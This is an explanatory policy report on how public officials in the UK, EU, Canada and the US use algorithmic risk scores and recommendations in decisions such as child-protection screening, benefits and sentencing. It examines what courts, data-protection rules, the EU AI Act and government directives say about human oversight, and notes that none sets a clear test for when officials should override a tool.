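# Standards for public officials who use algorithmic tools, and the lack of guidance on when to override them

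## What happens when a computer recommends an official decision?

Public agencies decide individual cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit, which tax returns to review further, or whether a report of child neglect warrants a visit. Officials increasingly see a computer program's output before they make these decisions. The program may apply fixed rules or be a statistical model fitted to thousands of past cases. Either kind is an *algorithmic tool* if an official uses its output in deciding a case. Output that points to a particular decision is an *automated recommendation*. The official can usually decide otherwise, and doing so in a particular case is an *override*.

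Central government departments in the United Kingdom must file a record in a public register for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 155 in November 2026, according to GOV.UK's index of pages by *Document type*. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* explains that departments spent 2025 writing up tools they had identified by March of that year, so some of the growth reflects existing tools rather than new ones. The total is only a rough count of the tools used in official decisions. It may be too low because that exercise left out arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) and because local councils,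 which run child protection in England, have no duty to file. It may be too high because the register includes chatbots that make no decisions.

### A call to a child-protection hotline

An invented case shows what an override involves. A teacher phones a county's child-protection hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry and unwashed several times this month. The hotline worker types in the names of the boy and the adults in his home. A tool searches the county's existing records, such as earlier reports and past investigations, and displays an estimated 30% chance that the boy will suffer serious harm within two years. The county has set the tool to recommend an investigation at 20% or above, so the screen also shows "investigate".

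Most of the earlier reports on this family concerned violence by the mother's former partner. A housing officer told the worker last week that he moved out four months ago and now lives in another state, but the records don't show this. The worker has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the recommendation and send an investigator, or override it and close the report without a visit. Sending an investigator would use up a visit that another family may need more, and would put this family through a state inquiry. Closing the report would leave the boy where he is, and if he is harmed, it will be after a teacher had warned the county.

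The pressure in this story is realistic. According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), American agencies receive about four million such calls a year, and workers must decide "in a matter of minutes" on limited information, with too few investigators to visit every family. The percentage is less realistic. The tool in that study shows a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the likelihood that the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. Its developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data. A real worker therefore has to work out what probability the score represents, and what the likelihood of removal implies about the likelihood of harm, before reaching the question that the invented worker starts with.

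### What the official may see

Child-protection tools mostly produce scores. Officials elsewhere face other kinds of output, and what counts as disagreeing changes with the kind.

- Some tools apply fixed eligibility rules and predict nothing. In guidance on its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the UK government made up the example of a council tool that allocates places at oversubscribed secondary schools by applying the published admissions criteria to each child. If such a tool goes wrong, somebody has entered a wrong fact or coded a criterion badly, and an official can find the mistake by working through the criteria by hand.
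- A risk score estimates how likely some event is. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists risk scoring for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, among the registered uses in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Nobody can check a score by hand in the same way, because a 30% estimate is compatible with either outcome.
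- A ranking puts cases in order so that officials with limited time can start at the top. The ICO's list includes tools that prioritize tax investigations. A case's place in a ranking depends on what else came in that week, and overriding means taking a case out of turn.
- A proposed action is a word such as "investigate" or "refuse". Often there is a score with a cut-off behind it, as at the invented hotline. Someone chose the cut-off, and an official who sees only the action cannot tell whether the case scored 21% or 90%.
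- Generated text is the newest kind. The OECD's directory entry on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a UK application that drafts fraud risk assessments from a set of source documents. An official can rewrite one paragraph of a draft and keep the rest, so there may be no clear moment of override.

### Wrong about one family, or wrong about many

The tool has not malfunctioned even if the hotline worker is right about the former partner. If its estimates are good, about thirty of every hundred children with records like this boy's will come to serious harm, and the worker has learned something that may set this boy apart from most of the hundred. A recommendation that is wrong for him but sound for the group is a *case error*, which an override can correct.

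Now suppose that the county's software has been merging the records of different men who share a name. This is a *tool error*, which makes the scores wrong for many families at once. A worker might notice that this family's file lists a stranger's offense and override the tool for that reason. The boy's case would then be decided correctly, but the other families' scores would stay wrong on every colleague's screen until the worker reported the suspected error to someone with the power to fix the software or switch it off, a step known as *escalation*. Tool errors do happen in live use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided cases when some of the scores on their screens were wrong.

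An official handling a single case will find it hard to tell whether a score is wrong only for that case or the tool itself is faulty. The outcome of the case is little help, because when a tool correctly estimates a 30% risk of serious harm, no serious harm follows in about seven of ten such cases. Staff impressions don't settle the question either. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), from the county's Department of Human Services, reports an early staff survey in which 72% of call screeners thought that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate. One would expect that result whether the tool was faulty or worked well but lacked information the screeners had. An agency could begin to separate the two explanations by collecting many overrides, with the reasons for each, and looking for a pattern.

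The same distinction appears in policy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a single prediction at the moment the tool produces it. *Institutional oversight* is control over whether and how an agency uses the tool at all, and the hotline worker has almost none of it.

### Discretion, rules and standards

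The worker can override the tool only because the law grants *discretion*, an official's freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse, so Allegheny's tool doesn't affect whether those reports are investigated. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), county staff may choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. The teacher's call about a hungry child would belong to this second group.

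The political scientist Lipsky (1980) gave the classic account of officials in this position in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. His "street-level bureaucrats" are public workers, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who "interact directly with citizens in the course of their jobs" and have substantial discretion. Police officers, for example, choose whom to arrest and whose behavior to overlook. Lipsky argued that such choices together effectively become the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. By Lipsky's argument, if most of an office does this, the office effectively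 has a policy of using only extreme scores, even if no manager ever adopted one.

Lipsky also wrote that the public expects street-level bureaucrats to respond to each person individually, but their caseloads force them to process people in bulk. They cope by inventing routines and simplifications, some fair and some amounting to stereotypes. When an office adopts an algorithmic tool, the tool may replace a bad shortcut with a better one, or doing what the score suggests may become another shortcut.

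Lawyers describe a related tension with the terms *rule* and *standard*. Once the facts are clear, a rule decides the matter. A standard leaves more to judgment, typically by naming considerations to weigh. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), an introduction for law students, illustrates the difference with eligibility for the US presidency. "At least 35 years old" is a rule. "Sufficiently mature" would be a standard, and it might exclude some sixty-year-olds and admit some people of twenty. Rules make decisions predictable, at the price of unfair results in cases that their drafters did not foresee. Standards can accommodate the unforeseen case, but people find it harder to know in advance what they require. (The word also has an everyday sense, a published set of requirements. A *responsible-use standard*, meaning a written set of duties for officials and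 agencies that use a tool, is a standard in that everyday sense and could contain rules.)

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) observed that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Writing a rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same kind of decision recurs often, because the drafter works through the problem once and others don't have to repeat that work. Choosing whether to investigate a hotline report is among the most frequent official decisions.

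The hypothetical county's 20% cut-off works like a rule. The worker's freedom to depart from it restores the flexibility of a standard, but without even the guidance a standard gives on what to consider.

### Why agencies want tools, and why they keep the official

Consistency is a major reason to use these tools. Two hotline workers may treat the same report differently, and the same worker may treat it differently at different times, but a tool without a random element always produces the same score from the same data. Accuracy is another reason. An Allegheny screener can see hundreds of data elements about the people named in a report, far more than anyone can weigh during a call, and the county introduced its tool to condense them into one number. Saving money is a third. The ICO cites an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that the algorithms it uses to detect Universal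 Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. This is the department's own forecast, made in a plan for fighting fraud, so it is stronger evidence of why the department uses the algorithms than of how much they save.

The research on accuracy supports both enthusiasts and critics of algorithms. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. He also cites tools in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare that had notably high error rates, and others that were biased against women, minorities or people on low incomes. These findings concern different tools, so an official cannot assume that a particular tool works well just because algorithms in general show promise.

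Agencies keep a person in the decision partly to guard against such errors, but they would have reason to do so even if the tools were excellent. A tool works from the data it receives, and the person taking the call may hear something that no database contains, such as where a violent man now lives. Many people also believe that the state owes them a decision that responds to their own circumstances, and Green argues that agencies draw part of their legitimacy from being able to give one. In 1980 Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". That unease has lasted, and the ICO reports that 91% of UK adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. Data protection law in Europe and the UK also attaches special conditions to significant decisions that involve no meaningful human participation.

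Letting an official decide whether to follow a tool's recommendation may combine the tool's consistency with the official's judgment. But every override gives up some consistency, and an official who never overrides the tool contributes no judgment. The value of the arrangement therefore depends on officials overriding the tool in the right cases.

### Permission without a test

Allegheny County has used its screening tool since August 2016. Allegheny County DHS's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool is "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) adds that screeners and their supervisors may use the score as guidance and keep discretion in all cases. Screeners may therefore disagree with the score, but neither statement gives an *override criterion*,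 a stated test for when to do so.

An agency could have a good reason for leaving the matter there. Nobody can list in advance every fact that a caller might mention, and a clumsy test could stop a worker from acting on the one that matters. But a test need not be a list of facts, and without any test the worker at the invented hotline must decide alone whether a housing officer's remark is reliable enough to act on, and how far the former partner's departure lowers the 30%. The estimate may already allow for part of what the worker knows, because the tool's developers fitted it to old cases, and in some of those a violent partner had presumably moved out as well. The worker must also decide whether the risk has to fall below the county's 20%, or whether a different figure may apply to a family that seems to be coping.

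Two workers could hear the same facts, make opposite decisions, and both comply with the instruction "you may override". A supervisor reviewing either decision a year later would have little to judge it by except what happened to the boy.

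## What does the law require of the official who decides?

Officials are bound by law as well as by their agency's instructions. Administrative law, the body of rules on how public bodies may use their powers, applies whether or not a computer is involved. Data protection law and the European Union's AI Act add duties specific to algorithmic tools. These laws do much to ensure that an official can disagree with a tool, but provide much less guidance on when to do so.

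### A discretion that the official has to exercise

Long before officials had software, English courts held that an official given discretion by law must exercise it and may not surrender it to anyone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission on such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could ask for his colleague's opinion and give it great weight, but he could not treat it as decisive.

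A score can play the role that the agriculture minister played in *Lavender*. If an official refuses a benefit because the screen shows "refuse", and would have refused whatever else the file contained, a court that followed *Lavender* should find that the official exercised no discretion.

Cut-offs are still lawful. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a government department had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, including gas cylinders on which British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. The judges held that a department with many applications to handle may adopt a policy, so long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that reasoning, an English council could tell hotline staff to investigate at 20% and above, but could not tell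 them to ignore a housing officer who reports that a violent partner has moved out.

Officials must also consider the facts that matter to a decision and disregard those that don't. Courts check whether an official considered a relevant fact, but they leave its weight to the official unless the result is so unreasonable that no sensible official could have reached it. Many statutes also require written reasons, and English courts sometimes require them as a matter of fairness where no statute does. Reasons make the other duties easier to enforce, because a letter that cites only a score suggests the official looked at nothing else.

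A Canadian case suggests that an agency can fairly easily defend a decision made with the help of software. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man challenging the refusal of his work permit argued that Chinook, a program visa officers use to process applications, had really made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, with software assembling some of the input. The judge added that whether the decision stood depended on whether it was reasonable, not on whether anyone had used artificial intelligence. An officer who had followed the software without thinking could pass that test if the file happened to support the result.

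### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions in which people play no real part. It gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need the last exception.

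The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it much less safe for an agency to rely on an official's final step to stay outside Article 22 when it decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the company held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

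According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to an applicant with a low score. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how the score worked.

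A Dutch government paper published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, concludes from the judgment that a decision counts as automated if the outcome depends mainly on a score, even when a person takes the last step. The CJEU case involved one company that calculated the score and another that made the decision, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that calculates its own scores. The judges also did not say how strongly a decision must depend on a score to count as automated, though they accepted that "almost all cases" was enough.

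An agency's *override rate*, the share of recommendations that its officials reject or change, is by itself poor evidence of whether they check those recommendations. Officials who carefully check an excellent tool might agree with it 98% of the time, and so might officials who approve a bad tool's recommendations without checking them. An agency worried about Article 22 could also raise its override rate by encouraging overrides that make its decisions worse.

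The Dutch data protection authority has had to apply these ideas to working government systems. In an October opinion, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that agencies may use tools to pick out risky cases without a specific law if they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and follow the selection with an assessment that involves "meaningful human intervention". The national tax administration, the Belastingdienst, did not clearly meet the last condition. Its published response lists the authority's concerns, including that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did. In a letter of August 8, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) repeated that it wanted a person to intervene meaningfully before anyone the tool had selected faced any significant consequence.

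The authority had published general guidance two weeks earlier and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the aim as careful decisions that do not accidentally exclude or discriminate against people. The authority's summary of the consultation, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records that organizations wanted fairly basic help, including clearer definitions and practical examples. Several respondents also asked what legal status the document would have.

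### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Organizations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let him or her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

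Article 22A now defines a decision as *solely automated* if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the four safeguards apply only to such decisions. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. A claimant is therefore entitled to the safeguards if an official approved a refusal without considering it, but will have trouble finding out that this happened.

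The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for the police. A force may dispense with the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is looser, because the restrictions do not apply if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, apparently even if nobody uses it.

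The Act contains no definition of meaningful involvement. The UK regulator proposed one in draft guidance of March 31, 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
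- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and other factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The organization should also keep a record of what the person did.

Applied strictly, the test would cover a lot of ordinary office behavior. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter on recruitment, describes a manager whose software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time. The caseworkers in Eiermann and colleagues' transcripts similarly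 attended to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle, though disregarding a score is not the same as accepting it without review.

The fifth criterion is a weak guide to overriding because, read literally, it directs the reviewer to the data and factors behind the decision. For a recommendation, those are whatever the tool used, but a hotline worker can often add information the tool never had. The draft comes nearest to an override criterion in its explanation of timing, which requires that a person can still change the outcome "where appropriate" but does not explain when a change is appropriate.

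In 2019 the ICO was already telling reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation instead of routinely applying it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding a recommendation, and wanted organizations to flag reviewers who always agreed with the tool and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The five criteria of 2026 are less firm in that they include neither point, although the draft describes them as non-exhaustive.

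Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance concedes that organizations can be unsure what meaningful involvement looks like. It considered a more ambitious option, in which the regulator would have described the stages of automation in detail, said which degrees of human involvement were meaningful, and commissioned a review of technical measures. That option scored green on everything except deliverability, where it scored red because of the time and resources it would need and the burden on smaller organizations. Even this option would have addressed how deeply a person must be involved, but not when that person should disagree with the tool.

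The guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on May 29, 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On November 13, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The older guidance is due to be withdrawn only when the new text is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

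Regulations in force since May 12, 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code of practice with more legal weight (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The regulator was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Article 22D also lets ministers specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. That power, too, concerns whether a person took part, not the grounds on which the person should decide.

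### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit legal power to override. That power applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and various tools for policing, migration and the courts.

Article 14 mainly places a duty on the companies that build these systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system at all. The article also names *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is a modest aim, since someone can be aware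 of the bias and still give in to it.

Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems, including public agencies, to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an organization has reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. An official who suspects a tool error can therefore report the suspicion, at least if the agency has arranged for staff doubts to reach whoever can suspend the tool.

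The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Officials using an ordinary risk tool need a reason to depart from its output, but here the two people need a reason to accept it.

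None of this binds agencies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as benefit tools, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### American judges and their risk scores

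When defendants in the United States have challenged the use of risk scores in sentencing, state supreme courts have pointed to the judge's discretion. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), an Indiana judge had referred at sentencing to a man's scores on two standard questionnaires, one about his risk of reoffending and the other about substance dependence. The Indiana Supreme Court approved. It held that judges may use such scores to supplement their own assessment, for instance when they choose a form of supervision, but may not treat a score as an aggravating circumstance or use it to determine the length of the sentence.

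*State v. Loomis* (2016) was harder because the tool, COMPAS, belonged to a company that kept its workings secret. Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not check his score's accuracy, and that using a score based on group data had denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that the score was one factor among many and that the judge was free to disagree with it. It held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court also required written warnings to judges, including that COMPAS scores describe groups and that some studies had questioned whether the tool rated minority offenders too high.

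Both courts treated discretion as a safeguard without evidence of how judges use it. The requirement in *Loomis* to name independent factors is easy to satisfy, because most sentencing files contain grounds for both a severe sentence and a lenient one. A judge could let the score decide and then cite the factors that agree with it. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately in *Loomis* that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Trial judges who understand it no better will have difficulty deciding how far to discount a score.

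### How close the law comes to naming grounds

The law gives some grounds for overriding a recommendation. English courts can set aside a decision that rests on a clear and important mistake of fact, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. At the invented hotline, one file contained a stranger's offense. An official who knows that a recommendation depends on someone else's record should not rely on it as it stands, but might still reach the same result on the remaining facts.

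The law protects new information less strongly. Under *British Oxygen* the worker has to listen to the housing officer's news, and the duty to consider relevant facts supports the same requirement. But the law leaves the worker almost entirely free to decide how much weight to give that news. If two workers reached opposite decisions on the same news, an English court would probably uphold both, provided each had explained the decision sensibly.

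Other texts contain hints of a test. The *Loomis* court said that corrections staff should disregard scores that are inconsistent with other factors, and it expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. But almost every case includes some factor that points away from the score, and the court did not say how serious the inconsistency has to be. Under rules that a Dutch municipality published in the Gemeenteblad (2025), the official municipal gazette, officials must compare an AI system's result with the specific situation and consider all relevant facts. They may not claim that the system left them no choice. The rules do not specify what would justify departing from the result.

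Courts have sometimes examined the tool itself, not just a single decision made with it. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal prison service had broken a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years of doubts about whether certain risk tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, but kept using them without finding out. The duty fell on the service, which could commission the research. An individual parole officer could not, and would have had no sound way of knowing which Indigenous prisoners' scores to override.

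Legislators can set a criterion for overrides when they want one. English judges, for example, must follow official sentencing guidelines, which set out ranges of sentences for each offense, unless doing so would be "contrary to the interests of justice." A judge who departs from them must explain why. These guidelines are documents, not software, and the test is very broad, but it puts the burden of justification on the judge who departs. Because lawyers can appeal, higher courts regularly decide whether a judge's reason was good enough. Over time, their rulings make the test more specific, which has not happened with rules that simply permit officials to override a score.

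## What do government-wide policies say about overriding?

Central governments also write policies for their own departments, usually through a treasury, a cabinet office or a digital agency. Officials must follow the binding ones as part of their job, though members of the public often cannot enforce them in court. Such a policy could contain an override criterion or require each agency to write one for every tool it uses, much as several governments already require agencies to assess a tool's risks before using it.

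### Forty-one policies in 2022

Green collected 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee government algorithms. They were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by the principle each one stressed.

- Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. All of these are laws or bills, and many of those from outside Europe, such as Kenya's and Brazil's, contain restrictions like the GDPR's. Twelve give people a right to have a human reconsider the decision afterwards.
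- Fourteen stress the official's discretion. Ten of these are the documents about American risk tools, and Canada's directive on automated decisions is another.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters recognized that an official can approve a result without thinking about it.

None of the last seven policies defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three recurring ideas in them: the official must be able to disagree with the tool, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information without relying on the tool. The UK regulator's five draft criteria of 2026 develop the same ideas. An official could meet all three requirements and still not know whether to reject a particular recommendation.

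The survey is weaker evidence about override criteria than about the word "meaningful". Green found the 41 documents through searches, literature and news stories, and chose to include two sets of controversial American tools, so they are not a representative sample. Green also categorized the documents by what they emphasize, and one that emphasizes discretion might still include a test for when to use it. Green's main purpose was to argue that officials cannot reliably catch algorithms' mistakes, however well a policy describes their role.

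### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making regulates the official's role in more detail than most central policies. It was launched in 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it binds about 97 federal institutions. It applies whenever a tool gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation for a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if the officer makes the final decision. Fixed-rule software is covered if the rules replace or assist judgment, but a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, an age set by regulation, is not. Pilot projects are covered if they affect real applicants. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its own statute, and national security systems are also excluded.

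How much the directive requires depends on a questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the tool at one of four levels.

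The government last amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the amendments, attached these requirements to each level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effect of the decision | Little or none, easily reversed | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
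| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | Only a person | Only a person |
| What people do | Check quality; can override | Check quality; can override | Review results for accuracy and appropriateness; can override | Same as Level III |
| Training | General | General | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Outside experts consulted | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
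| Who approves the tool | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The final text numbers some clauses differently from the draft, so other details may have changed as well.

Suppose a department builds a tool to recommend which work permits to refuse, and the tool's risk score is 90 out of 169, or 53%. That makes it a Level III tool, so an officer must make each decision. If the department also earns 60 points for safeguards, exactly 80% of the maximum, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II. The directive would then allow the software to refuse applicants by itself, so good safeguards can remove the officer from the decision. The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a department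 that knows little about its tool may end up with lighter duties.

If the tool stays at Level III, an officer reviews its recommendation "for accuracy and appropriateness". For example, the tool might recommend refusing a nurse because of a two-year gap in her employment, when she has written that she was caring for her dying father. The officer can confirm that the gap is real, but still has to decide whether refusal is appropriate, which was the original question. Two officers could decide differently and both comply with the review requirement.

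The draft does require "clearly defined human involvement" at Levels III and IV. A department could meet that requirement either by writing down when its officers should depart from a recommendation or with a flowchart showing the step at which an officer looks at the file.

### What the 2025 amendments were meant to add

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels, but it did not mention overrides. The draft amendments gave people the power to override at every level. They also extended training to the lowest level, which had required none, and to Level II, which had required only documentation. But they dropped a requirement to verify that staff at Level IV had completed their training.

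The draft's most useful addition for a standard on overriding is a duty to keep records. A department must document overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use them to find and correct problems. Such records can reveal errors in a tool. If officers in six offices all override the work-permit tool when the applicant is a nurse, someone should check how the tool assesses nurses.

The draft doesn't expressly require officers to give reasons for overriding, and without them the records would show where officers disagreed with the tool but not why. The records might also discourage overriding, because rejecting a recommendation creates an entry that a manager may read, while accepting a bad one creates an entry only if the applicant complains or something else goes visibly wrong.

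Above Level I, another draft clause would require a department that refuses a benefit or service to explain the main factors behind the tool's output and how officers used it. This might help the applicant, because an officer who has to write that explanation has a reason to think about the recommendation before accepting it, unless the department supplies a standard paragraph.

### What Canada's register leaves out

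In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 AI systems. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes it as an early version, compiled from existing sources such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry to see how it described the people using the system. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but the register mostly describes technical capabilities and efficiency gains rather than what those employees do with the output.

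The border agency's Fuzzy Search is the clearest example. It compares travelers with government records, ranks the possible matches and raises security flags. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet the entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the matches. A reader cannot tell from it whether a flag on a traveler who shares a name with a wanted person is advice, triggers compulsory screening, or is something officers have informally learned to take seriously.

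Das and colleagues also report that entries for systems used in medical adjudication and security screening rarely specify how staff are trained to interpret results or recognize failures. Many entries do not mention possible errors, even for tools that classify or summarize, which are certain to make some. An officer who relied on such an entry would have no basis for deciding how much to doubt a result.

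Some systems, including Chinook, the visa-processing software at issue in *Haghshenas*, are missing, at least under their usual names. Departments are also supposed to publish their impact assessments, but Das and colleagues cite a separate count that found publicly available assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

These findings cover only what the government publishes. The border agency may have a detailed manual on reviewing matches, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not capture the daily practice of frontline staff. The fields they list, such as a system's developer, data sources and status, also don't include one for how officers review its output, so some of the missing information is probably due to the design of the form. Adding a field would be easy, and the UK's transparency standard already has departments describe how people review a tool's output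 and what training they need.

### The American memo

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the central policy. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced an OMB memo from the previous administration, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier memo had introduced minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. M-25-21 binds federal executive agencies, except for their national security systems, and according to a footnote it creates no rights for the public. It does not cover state or county governments, so it does not apply to Allegheny's hotline or Wisconsin's sentencing judges.

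The OMB memo's main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, such as judging eligibility for federal benefits or assessing the risk that a foreign national poses, but an agency can document why a particular tool does not qualify. Unlike Canada's directive, the memo excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It also largely exempts small pilot programs.

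The memo requires agencies that use high-impact AI to give each tool's operators periodic training in how to interpret and act on that tool's output. Agencies must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when appropriate, timely human review for people affected by a decision. The memo doesn't explain what makes oversight suitable. It is much more specific about administrative structure, giving every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and setting that officer's minimum grade. It also doesn't require a person to make the final decision, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices after a written risk assessment.

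Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the tools concerned. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance and reported that some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency, had met the requirements. Others still had work to do or had reclassified some of their tools, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

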